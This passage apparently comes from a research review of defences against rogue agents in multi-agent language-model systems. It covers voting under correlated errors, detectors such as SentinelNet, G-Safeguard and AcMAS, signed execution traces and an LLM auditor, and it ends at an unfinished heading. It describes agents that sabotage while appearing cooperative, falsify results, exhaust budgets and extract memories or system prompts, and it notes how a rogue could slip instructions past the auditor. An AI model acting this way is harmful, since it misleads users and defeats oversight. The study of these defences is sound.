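Berdoz and colleagues first ran 600 games without any rogues, with groups of 4, 8 and 16 agents. The agents ran Qwen3-8B or Qwen3-14B, two small open models. Only 41.6 per cent of the games succeeded. The success rate was 67.4 per cent with Qwen3-14B and 15.8 per cent with Qwen3-8B. It fell as groups grew, from 46.6 per cent with 4 agents to 33.3 per cent with 16.

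A short program could solve this version of the game in one round by having every agent announce its starting number and adopt the lowest. The failures therefore come from leaving the protocol to the models. Ordinary code can count votes and apply a fixed rule, while the models supply only the proposals. More capable models may well manage the game unaided, but there would still be little reason to rely on them for this.

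Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four rogues to a group of eight honest agents running Qwen3-14B. They told each rogue to prevent agreement while appearing cooperative. Even one rogue sharply reduced the number of successful games. The honest agents rarely settled on an invalid number, and most failed games ran out of time. The rogues did this even though the rules forced them to send the same message to everyone, which ruled out equivocation. The researchers tested only one rogue strategy and ran 25 games for each number of rogues.

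A stalled group is usually safer than one that agrees on a falsehood, because its owners can see that something has gone wrong. But a rogue can still easily block the work by making the group stall. Even in the games without rogues, a prompt warning that malicious agents might be present lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate from 75.4 to 59.1 per cent.

C's false revenue figure falls between the arithmetic problems and this game because the revenue has a correct value, but D lacks the document that would reveal it. None of the four studies tests this situation directly, but the rules of Self-Anchored Consensus suggest that C's figure could get through. Under its scoring prompt, an agent should give 0.5 to an answer it is uncertain about. If D gives 0.5 to every figure, including its own guess, no figure scores below D's own, so the filter doesn't discard C's figure or any other.

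### When honest agents make the same mistake

Suppose seven honest agents vote on a yes-or-no question, and each has a 0.2 probability of being wrong. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least four are wrong is the sum of four terms:

35 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8³ + 21 × 0.2⁵ × 0.8² + 7 × 0.2⁶ × 0.8 + 0.2⁷ ≈ 0.033

If seven agents are each wrong 20 per cent of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong about 3.3 per cent of the time. If all seven always fail together, the majority is wrong 20 per cent of the time, as often as a single agent.

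Most real groups probably lie between these extremes. Suppose that 10 per cent of questions mislead all honest agents at once, and that each agent errs independently on the rest with a probability of one in nine. Each agent is still wrong 20 per cent of the time, but the majority is now wrong 10.4 per cent of the time. Adding more agents hardly helps, because the majority is still wrong on the 10 per cent of questions that mislead everyone. If all errors were independent, the majority of 21 agents would be wrong only about 0.1 per cent of the time.

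When rogue agents always vote for the wrong answer, fewer honest agents have to err for the majority to be wrong. The table gives the probability of a wrong majority among seven agents in this case.

| Rogues among the seven | Independent errors | Half of each agent's errors shared | All errors shared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.3% | 10.4% | 20% |
| 1 | 9.9% | 11.9% | 20% |
| 2 | 26.3% | 18.8% | 20% |

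With two rogues and independent errors, mistakes by two of the five honest agents are enough to make the vote go wrong. This would happen more than a quarter of the time, even if all honest agents counted the same votes. Shared errors do slightly less harm than independent ones in this case because they concentrate the honest agents' mistakes in fewer votes, but they do more harm when there is one rogue or none.

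*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models often make the same mistakes. When two of Meta's Llama models both answered a question incorrectly, they gave the same wrong answer 97 per cent of the time, which is unsurprising because Meta built one from the other. But a model from Google and one from Writer, another AI company, matched on 99.87 per cent of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company had announced any connection between the models. Both models were wrong on about 22 per cent of all questions. Owners who choose models from different companies may therefore still get the same errors. More accurate models also had more strongly correlated errors, so voting may become less useful as a safeguard as models improve.

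A high rate of matching errors does not by itself show how often a group will fail. Suppose two models each miss 20 questions out of 100, miss ten of the same ones, and give the same wrong answer to eight of those. Their answers match on 80 per cent of the questions that both miss. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) uses a broader measure, which also counts questions that only one model misses. At least one model misses each of 30 questions, so the pair's score is 8 out of 30, or about 27 per cent. The broader measure is more informative for a voting group because it reflects how often the second model could have corrected the first.

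*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) compared OpenAI's GPT-4.1 with three of Anthropic's Claude models on 46 difficult science questions. All four were wrong on six of them. When GPT-4.1 and a Claude model gave the same wrong answer, both tended to have high confidence scores. The sample was small, and in at least one comparison the rate of identical errors did not differ significantly from chance. But the result is another reason not to weight votes by confidence, even when agents report it honestly.

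*Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) shows the effect on an actual vote most clearly. It tested 15 models on multiple-choice questions. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. A majority vote of all 15 was right on 84.3 per cent of the questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 per cent. Weaker models in the group may explain part of the gap. But at least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, so the group voted down a correct answer on about 14 per cent of them, without any member having to lie.

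## Detectors that find a suspect agent and cut it off

Voting leaves a rogue agent in the group, where it can mislead the others again on the next question. A detector tries to identify the rogue so that the other agents can stop listening to it. Researchers have built detectors that grade each agent's answers, look for suspicious patterns in who writes what to whom, or read the numbers inside an agent's model. All of them need information and permissions that may be hard to get in a network with many owners.

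### Grading a peer's answers

Feng and Pan (2025), in *SentinelNet*, give every agent its own detector, a small language model that grades the other agents' answers during a debate. They trained it on simulated debates in which one or two of five agents tried to mislead the rest. Each training example contains a question with a summary of the debate so far, a good answer, a bad answer and a reference answer. The detector gives each answer a score, R, and training minimises

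−log σ(R(good) − R(bad)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ).

This loss is 0.13 when the good answer scores 2 points more than the bad one and 2.13 when it scores 2 points less, so training pushes the detector to rank good answers above bad ones. A second term compares the good answer with the reference answer in the same way.

Feng and Pan labelled the debates by whether the final answer was correct. The detector therefore learns to recognise wrong or misleading answers, but it cannot distinguish an honest mistake from a lie.

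In every round of a debate, each agent's detector goes through three steps:

1. It scores every agent's latest answer in the light of the question and a summary of the earlier rounds.
2. It adds the k agents with the lowest scores to a blacklist.
3. Its agent ignores everyone on the blacklist for the rest of the debate and writes its next answer from what remains.

Feng and Pan call the score "credit", but it resets each round, and only the blacklist carries over. An agent that came last in one round stays on the blacklist even if all its later answers are right.

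The fixed quota is a weakness because nobody knows beforehand how many rogues there are. If there are none, each detector still blacklists at least k honest agents. A detector also needs several rounds to list all the rogues when there are more than k.

The main tests used eight agents, three of them malicious. In a comparison with other methods, the detector classified 85.9 to 92.1 per cent of agents correctly, depending on the question set, although the paper's abstract claims detection "close to 100%" within two rounds. The detector missed 9 to 14 per cent of the rogues and flagged 8 to 13 per cent of the honest agents. With five honest agents per group, that is about one wrongly flagged agent in every two debates.

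The groups still answered much better with the detector than without it. Under one attack absent from the training data, accuracy rose from 74 per cent to 86 per cent by the third round. Without any attack, the groups got 97 to 98 per cent right.

SentinelNet suits a decentralized network in that each owner can run the detector and keep a blacklist without asking permission. An agent that one owner ignores can still deal with the others. But the design assumes that every agent can read the whole debate and that several agents answer the same question. In the four-firm chain, D receives its revenue figure only from C, so if D had to ignore its lowest-ranked supplier, it would have no source for that figure.

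Someone also has to train the detector on questions with known answers. If one developer does this for everyone, all agents will run copies of the same detector and share its weaknesses. If one copy misjudges an honest agent, every peer may then ignore that agent.

### Patterns in the message graph

*G-Safeguard* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) uses one detector for the whole group. After each round, the detector builds a graph with agents as nodes and messages as links. A text-embedding model turns each agent's statements and the messages on each link into lists of numbers that represent their meaning. A graph neural network then updates each agent's numbers several times, using the numbers for the agents that write to it and for their messages, and estimates the probability that each agent is under attack.

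If the probability is high, G-Safeguard removes the agent's outgoing links for the next round. The suspect still receives messages but can't send its answers to other agents. Wang and colleagues also suggest milder responses, such as filtering the suspect's messages or warning the user.

They trained the network on simulated conversations in which they knew which agents were the attackers. In one test, agents running GPT-4o-mini were connected in a chain and answered common-sense questions. Without the defence, the attack's success rate rose from 29 per cent to 46 per cent after three rounds, but with it the rate was 27.5 per cent. On mathematics problems with GPT-4o, the defence made almost no difference (10.8 per cent without it and 10.0 per cent with it) because the attack was already becoming less successful without it. The trained network also worked on larger groups without retraining.

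G-Safeguard did worse when the developers of competing methods tested it. Feng and Pan found that it classified 68 to 73 per cent of agents correctly. Such comparisons tend to favour the developers' own methods, but these used different attacks from the original study, and a deployed detector will also face unfamiliar attacks.

Whoever runs this detector must be able to read all the messages and cut any link. The operator of a marketplace or a shared blackboard might have that power, but none of the four firms does. D could build a graph only from its own messages, which would contain little besides the link from C. Owners could pool their messages, but they would have to reveal confidential business to whoever runs the detector and trust that party not to cut off its competitors.

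Later graph detectors also need a record of the interactions across the group. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) tracks how errors spread through a collaboration over time, and *TopoSHIELD* (Huang, Wang and colleagues) rearranges the links according to the risk on each. Pan, Liu and colleagues, in *Explainable and Fine-Grained Safeguarding of LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, criticise earlier graph detectors for overlooking revealing words and for being hard to interpret. An owner whose agent has lost its customers will want a reason, and a probability from a neural network gives them little basis for challenging the decision.

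### Reading a model's internal activations

An attacker can disguise a harmful message as an ordinary one, so Xu, Tan and colleagues look at a model's internal activations in *When Agents Go Rogue* (2026). Their system, AcMAS, reads the activations in the model's last layer when it produces the final piece of an answer.

AcMAS first records these activations while agents do ordinary work without an attack. It scales each recording to the same length and averages them to get a profile of normal behaviour, μ. When an agent later produces an answer with activations h, the system measures their distance from the profile:

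δ = 1 − cos(h, μ)

The distance is 0 if the two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 1 if they are unrelated. AcMAS flags an agent if δ is above 0.12, a threshold that Xu and colleagues chose using test data with known attackers.

AcMAS then tries to repair the agent. It shifts the activations part of the way towards the normal profile and has the model write its answer again:

h′ = h + λ(μ − h), where λ = (δ − 0.12)/(0.35 − 0.12), limited to between 0 and 1.

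For example, an agent with a distance of 0.20 gets λ = 0.08/0.23, or about 0.35, so the system moves its activations about a third of the way to the profile. At a distance of 0.35 or more, the system replaces the agent's activations with the profile.

Xu and colleagues compare detectors by F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is high only if both are high. In synchronous groups, where all agents work in rounds, AcMAS scored 0.94 and G-Safeguard 0.72. In asynchronous groups, where each agent starts when a task reaches it, AcMAS scored 0.93 and the graph baselines 0.38. The 0.38 appears to be an average of G-Safeguard, which averaged about 0.43 alone, and a weaker graph detector called BlindGuard. The 0.94 and 0.38 aren't directly comparable, because the synchronous setting is easier than the asynchronous one.

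The asynchronous result matters more for a decentralized network, since independent owners are unlikely to synchronize their agents. Xu and colleagues attribute the graph detectors' decline to late and missing messages, which make the graph differ from those used to train the detectors. AcMAS checks each agent separately and does not need the graph.

AcMAS does need a profile suited to the agents' current work. When Xu and colleagues built one from agents answering common-sense questions and then gave the agents tasks with software tools, AcMAS flagged every honest agent. It still flagged them all after they added 100 recordings of honest tool use to the 100 old ones. With 200 added, the false-positive rate fell to 16 per cent, and with 300 to 7 per cent. They recommend discarding the old profile when the work changes, since 50 to 100 new recordings are enough to build another. But someone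 must first notice the change and be sure that the new recordings come from agents that are not under attack.

A rival owner might not want to expose its model's activations, because they might reveal something about the private instructions and documents the agent is working with. Peers also couldn't easily verify the activations, because a dishonest owner could submit ones from a harmless run. An owner that rents a closed model from a provider usually cannot see them at all. Xu and colleagues therefore propose AcMAS for open models that an organisation runs on its own machines. They tested it only in groups where all agents run the same model.

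The repair requires even more access, because it changes the model's computation. AcMAS is therefore a tool for owners to protect their own agents. C's owner could use it to notice that a hidden instruction has taken over C, but it doesn't protect D's owner if C's owner is the culprit.

### Agents that hide their intent

A careful rogue agent is hard to find when its peers can see only each other's messages. In *Who's the Mole?*, Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2025) tested agents that appear cooperative while harming the group in one of four ways: holding out for an inferior solution, drawing the group towards a different question, presenting a falsehood as common knowledge, or wasting time.

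Decentralized groups succeeded at 84 per cent of programming tasks when there was no attack. One agent that shifted the question lowered this to 51 per cent, and one that spread falsehoods lowered it to 55 per cent. An agent that wasted time barely affected accuracy on knowledge questions, but it made the group use 68 per cent more tokens, the units of text that model providers charge for.

The same study proposes AgentXposed, which uses a language model to read an agent's early messages and rate the agent from 1 to 10 on the six traits of HEXACO, a model of human personality that includes honesty and humility. The language model updates the ratings as the conversation continues. If they shift by more than one point on average, AgentXposed questions the agent and adapts each question to the previous answer, a method borrowed from police interrogation. The ratings require no access to the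 agent's instructions or model.

The table shows the results for decentralized groups.

| What the hidden rogue does | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Holds out for an inferior solution | 82% | 74% | 78% |
| Passes off a falsehood as common knowledge | 78% | 68% | 72% |
| Shifts the question | 78% | 66% | 72% |
| Wastes time | 76% | 56% | 65% |

AgentXposed missed nearly half of the time-wasting agents, but its F1 score was above 89 per cent against two undisguised attacks in groups with a central coordinator. Xie and colleagues got slightly better results on hidden rogue agents in layered groups than in decentralized ones, perhaps because agents with narrow, fixed duties have fewer innocent reasons to behave unusually.

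An owner could use this method on a stranger's agent, since it requires only conversation. But the suspect has to answer the questions, and its owner may refuse to pay for an interrogation. The ratings also use the agent's own early behaviour as a baseline, so an agent that is dishonest from the first message may show no change. The judge would then have to notice that the agent differs from the others.

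### Stopping a mistake before an agent acts

The detectors described so far respond to something an agent has already said. In *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration*, Barbi, Yoran and Geva (2025) try to intervene before an agent takes an irreversible step. They use "rogue" to mean a confused agent that could ruin the task for everyone, so their results provide little evidence about deliberate sabotage.

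They built a detective game in which one agent has a description of the culprit and another has descriptions of all the suspects. The agents exchange information until the first agent ends the game by accusing someone. A monitor tracks how confident each agent's model is when it names a suspect. If the model gives four suspects a 25 per cent probability each, its entropy, a measure of uncertainty, is 2 bits. If it gives one suspect 97 per cent and the other three 1 per cent each, the entropy is about 0.24 bits.

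The monitor combines entropy with two other measures of the distribution's shape and with the number of turns so far. Barbi and colleagues trained a simple classifier on games with known outcomes to predict from these numbers whether the agents would win. If the predicted chance of winning falls below a threshold, the monitor wipes the conversation and the agents start again. It may do this once or twice per game.

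With agents running Qwen-2.5-72B, the success rate rose from 59.8 per cent to 70.1 per cent with one restart and 72.2 per cent with two. Games with two restarts took 42.5 turns on average instead of 23.9. In a simulation where agents share a fish stock, groups running another Qwen model kept the stock alive in 55 per cent of runs instead of 35 per cent, but there were only 20 runs, so the uncertainty is about as large as the gain. On programming tasks, which Barbi and colleagues added in the published version, the improvement was at most 2.5 per cent.

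They also reviewed 50 alarms and found a fault in 76 per cent, most often that an agent had shared false information. They found nothing wrong in the other 24 per cent, so about a quarter of the restarts may have been unnecessary. A needless restart wastes some time but does much less harm than a needless expulsion.

An owner can put such a monitor on its own agent if the model provider supplies the probabilities. D's owner could hold back the financial report when D is unsure which revenue figure to use. But the firms would all have to agree to discard the whole conversation before they could restart it. An agent that lies deliberately may also be confident, and its owner could remove the monitor.

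### Ten rogues among a thousand agents

Precision falls when rogues are rare, as in the earlier example of one rogue among 1,000 agents. Laboratory groups contain a large share of rogues, such as three in eight, but an open network may contain very few.

Suppose 10 of 1,000 agents are rogue, and a detector has a recall of 90 per cent and a false-positive rate of 5 per cent. It flags 9 of the 10 rogue agents and about 50 of the 990 honest ones. If the network cuts off every flagged agent, it loses about 59 agents, of which only 9 are rogue. The detector's precision is therefore about 15 per cent.

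The table applies published error rates to the same network. The rates for G-Safeguard and AcMAS are averages where a study reports several sets of tasks.

| Detector | Who tested it | Rogues flagged (of 10) | Honest agents flagged (of 990) | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SentinelNet | Feng and Pan | 9 | 79 to 129 | 6–10% |
| G-Safeguard, synchronous | Xu and colleagues | 8 | 230 | 3% |
| G-Safeguard, asynchronous | Xu and colleagues | 5 | 473 | 1% |
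| AcMAS, synchronous | Xu and colleagues | 9 | 48 | 17% |
| AcMAS, asynchronous | Xu and colleagues | 9 | 57 | 14% |

These projections are rough, since error rates from small groups may not carry over to a large network. SentinelNet's error rates would depend heavily on the quota k. But the table shows why a high F1 can mislead. In the synchronous tests, where up to 40 per cent of the agents were compromised, AcMAS had an F1 of 0.94. With the same recall and false-positive rate, its F1 in this network would be about 0.28.

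If 10 of 1,000 agents are rogue, a detector with 90 per cent recall catches 9 of them. For at least half of the agents it flags to be rogue, it can wrongly flag at most 9 of the other 990, a false-positive rate of about 0.9 per cent. None of the detectors in the table comes close to a rate that low.

If exclusion is permanent, repeated checks cut off more honest agents over time. If an honest agent has a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm in each round, and the rounds are independent, its chance of at least one false alarm in ten rounds is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40 per cent. A network with 1,000 honest agents would cut off about 400 of them.

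A second, independent check helps a great deal. If it has the same error rates and the network cuts off only agents that fail both checks, the network will remove about 8 rogues and 2 or 3 honest agents, a precision of 77 per cent. Another copy of the same detector would not be independent. Comparing C's figure with the filing, or examining signed evidence of what C received and sent, would be more independent. Owners could also pool the verdicts of detectors they built separately, although rogue agents could then contribute false accusations.

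### Repair, isolation and the way back

The harm from wrongly isolating an agent depends on whether another agent can do its work. Xu and colleagues tested this with five specialised agents that answer questions by combining facts from several documents. With the same detector in both cases, the group produced a final answer in 98 per cent of tasks when AcMAS repaired the suspects, but in only 68 per cent when it isolated them. The attack succeeded in 5 per cent of cases with repair and 15 per cent with isolation.

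They illustrate the difference with a question about the country where J. R. R. Tolkien was born. One agent identifies him as the author, another looks up his birthplace, and a third names the country. An attacker has planted a false record that gives his birthplace as England. If the group isolates the second agent, the third has no birthplace from which to determine the country. After a repair, the second agent answers "Bloemfontein" and the third correctly concludes "South Africa".

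The repair probably works here because the model had already learned Tolkien's birthplace in training. It could not recover a revenue figure that appears only in a confidential filing, so C would have to read the document again. If C's owner had chosen to lie, there would be no fault in the model to repair.

Xie and colleagues compared isolating a suspect agent with reminding it of its role and task, a repair that outsiders can attempt. Against agents that insisted on inferior solutions, isolation worked better on knowledge and arithmetic questions, raising accuracy by around 10 percentage points in several settings. On programming tasks, isolation lowered accuracy, while reminders raised it by 2 to 4 points. The researchers suggest that programming benefits more from having another agent, even a suspect one.

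Cutting off the suspect may also come too late to undo its influence. When Barbi and colleagues restarted only the step of the agent that had triggered the alarm, the success rate did not improve (56.6 per cent, compared with 59.8 per cent without intervention). Restarting the conversation did improve it, presumably because the error was already in messages that both agents relied on. Similarly, the network can quarantine C and still publish the wrong revenue figure if D keeps that figure.

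Isolating honest nodes by mistake can also weaken a network's tolerance of the rogues that remain. Under the bound n ≥ 3f + 1, a network of ten nodes can withstand three Byzantine ones. If a detector removes one of the three along with three honest nodes, six nodes are left, two of them rogue. Withstanding two rogues requires seven nodes, so the network loses its guarantee even though it has fewer rogues than before.

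Whether an alarm justifies isolation therefore depends on how much harm the suspect could do. In the network of 1,000 agents, the detector flags 5.5 honest agents for every rogue. Cutting off every flagged agent is worthwhile only if a rogue would do more than 5.5 times as much harm as the loss of an honest agent. That may be true of an agent that can move large sums of money, but for most others a less drastic response makes more sense, such as having another agent repeat the work. An honest suspect can then keep working while its owner looks for the cause of the alarm.

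The designs differ in how an isolated agent can return. SentinelNet has no rule for removing an agent from a blacklist during a debate. The algorithm starts with an empty list, so running it again for the next question would readmit every agent, including the rogues. G-Safeguard rescores all agents after each round, and as Wang and colleagues write the rule, an agent that no longer looks suspicious could get its outgoing links back. An isolated agent still receives messages, so it can catch up with the group when it returns, but a real rogue could also keep reading the group's messages. AcMAS keeps the agent in the network and stops correcting it once its activations return to the normal range.

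None of these arrangements lets an accused owner contest the verdict. An owner that has found and removed a hidden instruction from its agent could ask for a trial period in which the agent does only work others can check. A marketplace operator could grant this for the whole market. Where each owner keeps a separate blacklist, the agent would have to regain its peers' trust one at a time.

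## Signed records and an auditor that assigns blame

A detector that works during a task can use only the messages it sees, and in a chain of firms each owner sees very few of the task's messages. In the method from Laws and colleagues, every agent signs what it did and passes the growing record to the next agent. An auditor reads the whole record after the task finishes, so nobody has to watch the entire task while it runs.

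### The harm one malicious agent can do

Laws and colleagues first measured the damage a malicious agent does in an unprotected system. They used AgentNet, a framework in which agents pass a task from one to the next. Groups of four agents worked on puzzles from HiddenBench, which splits the necessary facts among the agents so that none can solve a puzzle alone. The researchers ran five trials on each of 20 puzzles and made one randomly chosen agent malicious in every trial. Without an attacker, groups running OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol solved 91 per cent of the puzzles, and groups running Qwen3.8-27B, a smaller open model, solved 38 per cent.

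The malicious agent tried thirteen kinds of attack. Five were meant to produce a wrong answer: the agent gave a false answer itself, got an honest agent to give one, passed on a false intermediate result, rewrote the user's task or altered the list of completed work. Four wasted time and money by choosing the least capable successor, keeping the task in circulation, padding it with useless text or declaring itself the coordinator of all the other agents. The remaining four extracted information: one agent's stored memories, all agents' stored memories, the name of an agent's model or its private instructions.

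In the worst cases, every task that reached the malicious agent failed, the group read 7.7 times as many tokens, and the attacker obtained 94 per cent of the few old tasks that the victim's memory search had retrieved as relevant. The task reached the malicious agent in about 70 per cent of runs, so a user of the whole network would have lost about 70 per cent of the answers that an honest group gets right.

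Groups running GPT-6.1 Sol still solved 83 to 90 per cent of the puzzles while the malicious agent was extracting information, so a client who checked only the answers would have had little reason to suspect theft.

### A chain of signed messages

Laws and colleagues call their record a Verified Execution Trace. It relies on signatures and a hash function, which turns any text into a short fingerprint. Anyone can recompute the fingerprint from the text, a small change to the text produces a different one, and nobody can feasibly find two texts with the same fingerprint.

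The user starts the chain with a signed message that contains the task, a deadline and a list of the agents allowed to work on it. The agent at step i then adds the message

mᵢ = (ID, tsᵢ, i, D, Aᵢ, Aᵢ₊₁, Q_c, Q_r, P, H(mᵢ₋₁))

and signs its fingerprint. ID is the task's number, tsᵢ the time and D the deadline. Aᵢ and Aᵢ₊₁ are the sender and the receiver, Q_c is the work the sender has just completed, Q_r is the work that remains, and P is the user's list of allowed agents. The last field is the fingerprint of the previous message.

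In the financial report example, agent C's message would list its revenue figure of 120 million as completed work and the trend calculation as remaining work. It would also include the fingerprint of B's message. C would send D the whole chain, including the messages from the user, A and B. If C altered B's message, B's signature would no longer match it, and if C left the message out, the fingerprints would no longer connect.

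Before D accepts the task, it makes five checks:

1. The signature on C's message is valid. In the stricter mode, D checks every signature and fingerprint in the chain.
2. C and D are the sender and receiver named in the message, and both are on the user's list.
3. The task number, deadline and list match those the user signed.
4. The deadline has not passed, the timestamp is plausible and the step number is right.
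5. D has not accepted this step of this task before, which prevents replay.

D rejects the message if any check fails. Laws and colleagues recommend the stricter mode as the default because the cryptography takes so little time compared with language model calls.

The user's list also allows a simple form of quarantine. A user who no longer trusts C can leave it off the list for the next task, and honest agents will then refuse to pass C any of that work. Each user decides separately, so C can still work for others.

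### What the auditor can prove

When the task is over, the auditor repeats the cryptographic checks on the whole chain. It also checks that the receiver of each message sent the next one, that the times are in order and that the last message went to the user.

Laws and colleagues prove that a rogue agent has only a negligible chance of passing off a message as an honest agent's, or of changing what came immediately before an honest agent's message. To do either, it would have to forge a signature or find two texts with the same fingerprint. The guarantee covers what honest agents signed, but C can still write anything in its own message.

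The protocol also produces proof of equivocation, as signed orders do in the Byzantine generals problem. An honest agent accepts each step of a task only once, so two different messages for the same step, both with C's valid signature, prove C's guilt. A blockchain such as Ethereum can impose an automatic penalty based on such proof. But someone has to bring the two messages together. The auditor can ask every agent on the user's list for its copies, which will reveal any version that reached an honest agent. The protocol thus detects a split in the chain but does not prevent it.

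If an agent stops working, the auditor has no false message to find. Once the deadline has passed, the auditor asks the agents for their copies and takes the longest valid chain. Suppose it ends with a message from B to C. Either B never delivered the message, or C received it and did not pass the task on in time. If messages between honest agents always arrive and honest agents always respond in time, at least one of the two is malicious. The auditor cannot tell which, so it blames both.

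### Why a broken link implicates two agents

The same uncertainty arises when D rejects a message from C, saying its signature is invalid. C may have sent a bad message, or D may have received a good one and be lying about it. Only a trusted party that observed the exchange could tell which happened. Laws and colleagues therefore blame the link between C and D and treat both as suspects.

This idea comes from *ODSBR*, a protocol by Awerbuch, Curtmola and colleagues for wireless networks in which devices forward each other's data. If too many packets are lost, the sender searches for the place where they disappear. It asks a device in the middle of the route to confirm receipt, then one in the middle of the faulty half, and so on. On a route of eight links, three such steps are enough to find the faulty link. A rogue device can incriminate only its own links, not a link between two honest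 devices.

Awerbuch and colleagues' protocol then doubles the faulty link's weight, which makes future routes less likely to use it. The link returns to its normal weight after enough successful deliveries. If the sender lost 10 packets while finding the faulty link and tolerates a loss rate of 10 per cent, this takes 10/0.1 = 100 deliveries, provided no other link is under suspicion. The network never cuts off a device completely, which limits the harm from a false alarm.

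Laws and colleagues expect repeated blame to reveal the rogue agent. Suppose C is rogue and the auditor flags 12 links, which join C to A, B and D in turn. Each flagged link puts one mark against each of the two agents it joins, so C collects 12 marks and A, B and D collect 4 each. Honest agents get marks only from their dealings with C, because a link between two honest agents is never flagged.

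This depends on C spreading its misconduct across several agents. In the systems that Laws and colleagues study, each agent chooses its successor, so C could send all 12 bad messages to D. C and D would then have 12 marks each, and A and B would have none. D's good record with other agents might help to clear it, and D can protect itself by refusing further work from C. But an agent whose only supplier is C has no such record and may have no other source of work. Repeated blame is also slow, because it takes 12 incidents to collect 12 flagged links. Laws and colleagues did not test it in an experiment.

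### An auditor that reads the content

The signatures are valid even though C's figure of 120 million is wrong, so after the cryptographic checks, Laws and colleagues give the record to a language model (GPT-6.1 Sol in their tests). For each step, the model receives the task the agent was given, the part it chose to do, its result and the work it passed on. The model also receives the number of steps and the total time. They tell it what an attacker might want (a wrong answer, extra cost or confidential information) and ask it to name the malicious agent and give a reason.

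If B's signed message contains the text of the filing, the auditor can compare the 90 million there with the 120 million in C's message. The voting methods and detectors that had only C's figure could not make this comparison. But if B passed on only a reference to a confidential filing, nothing in the record contradicts C.

The table shows how much damage each attack did to groups running GPT-6.1 Sol and how well the auditor identified which agent caused it. Recall is the share of cases in which the culprit was among the agents the auditor blamed.

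| Attack | Harm when the task reached the attacker | Recall | Agents blamed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct falsification | 100% of tasks failed | 100% | 1 |
| Delegated falsification | 86% of tasks failed | 99% | 1 |
| Intermediate falsification | 46% of tasks failed | 83% | 1 |
| Task rewriting | 100% of tasks failed | 100% | 2 |
| Trace tampering | 43% of tasks failed | 100% | 2 |
| Weakest-link delegation | 3.7 times the input tokens | 92% | 1 |
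| Livelock | 3.5 times the input tokens | 100% | 1 |
| Context bloat | 7.7 times the input tokens | 100% | 2 |
| Self-appointed coordinator | 5.8 times the input tokens | 100% | 2 |
| Memory extraction, one agent | 94% of relevant memories leaked | 100% | 1 |
| Memory extraction, all agents | 93% of relevant memories leaked | 100% | 1 |
| Model fingerprinting | 66% match with the model's name | 100% | 1 |
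| System prompt extraction | 1% of the instructions leaked | 100% | 1 |

The auditor's recall averaged 98 per cent and its precision 83 per cent. Precision was lower because four kinds of attack broke a signature or fingerprint. In those cases the auditor blamed the link between two agents, and so blamed an honest agent as well as the culprit. If every kind of attack counts equally, the auditor named only the culprit in about 67 per cent of cases.

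The auditor was weakest on intermediate falsification, which is what C did. In HiddenBench each agent holds facts that the others lack, so a false report of such a fact may contradict nothing else in the record. Weakest-link delegation, on which the auditor's recall was 92 per cent, is easy to mistake for poor judgement.

The auditor's recall depended heavily on its prompt. On seven of the thirteen attacks, recall averaged 96 per cent with the researchers' own prompt and 64 per cent with one adapted from Who&When, a collection of failed multi-agent tasks. The adapted prompt has the auditor look for the agent whose mistake led to the wrong solution. Theft need not lead to a wrong solution, and recall with this prompt was only 14 per cent on memory extraction from one agent. Describing all thirteen attacks in the researchers' prompt raised its average only to 97 per cent.

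However, Laws and colleagues tested the auditor on records from their earlier attack experiments in the unprotected system, so the attackers had no auditor to evade. A rogue that knew the protocol would not rewrite the user's signed task, since the next agent would notice. It could instead put the same instructions into the field for remaining work, which it is allowed to fill in, and then only the language model could catch it. The 100 per cent recall for task rewriting is therefore little evidence of how often the auditor would catch this variant.

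Results on ordinary failures are much worse. *Cascade Failure Attribution for Multi-Agent Systems* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested several methods on the 184 failures in Who&When. GPT-5 working directly from the record identified the right agent in 44.6 per cent of cases. The best method identified the right agent in 72.3 per cent of cases and the exact step in half. It selected the 20 per cent of steps that looked most unusual, then gave a language model only those steps and the ones directly before and after them.

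Zhang and colleagues report that accuracy tends to fall as records get longer, because irrelevant detail hides the original error. GPT-5 was right in 48 per cent of cases in the part of the collection with shorter records and 36 per cent in the part with longer ones. The honest groups in the study by Laws and colleagues needed only about three steps per puzzle. The two results are not directly comparable, because honest mistakes and deliberate attacks leave different traces. Still, recall of 98 per cent is unlikely to carry over to tasks with hundreds of steps.

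### What happens when nobody is guilty

Laws and colleagues write that their prompt assumes "at most one adversarial agent", but in the appendix prompt they tell the model that exactly one agent is an adversary and that it must pick one even if none is obviously malicious. The auditor therefore cannot conclude that no agent is adversarial.

The study did not measure false accusations on clean records. If the model follows its instructions, it will accuse an honest agent every time it receives a clean record. About three in ten tasks in the experiments never reached the malicious agent, so their records could have been used to test this.

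Laws and colleagues defend the assumption by pointing out that the user need not audit every task and can call the auditor only after a wrong answer, a slow or expensive run, or signs of a leak. But honest groups also give wrong answers. Suppose a rogue sabotages 10 of a user's 1,000 tasks, and each sabotaged task ends in a wrong answer. If honest groups get 9 per cent of the other tasks wrong, as with GPT-6.1 Sol, that adds 89 wrong answers. A user who recognises and audits every wrong answer will receive 99 accusations, about 10 against rogues and 89 against honest agents, for a precision of about 10 per cent. With the weaker Qwen model, honest groups would produce 614 wrong answers and as many false accusations.

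The auditor labels the agent malicious, and a user who quarantines agents on that basis would mostly cut off honest ones. An honest agent that made the mistake may well deserve its owner's attention, since the owner can repair it.

An auditor could instead be allowed to blame several agents or none. *VerifyMAS* (2026) allows both, and its model can blame none if it cannot identify a culprit with confidence. *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026), a survey, defines attribution so that a normal run has no culprit. Researchers would then have to measure how often auditors are right to blame no one, which common tests do not do. The benchmark in *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (2026), for example, calculates accuracy only on failed runs.

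The auditor would be much more useful if its acquittals were reliable. Laws and colleagues report that an audit by the language model took 3.3 seconds on average, while an honest group running GPT-6.1 Sol took about 46 seconds to solve a puzzle. The user could therefore audit every result before acting on it without adding much time.

### PeerReview: witnesses and proof

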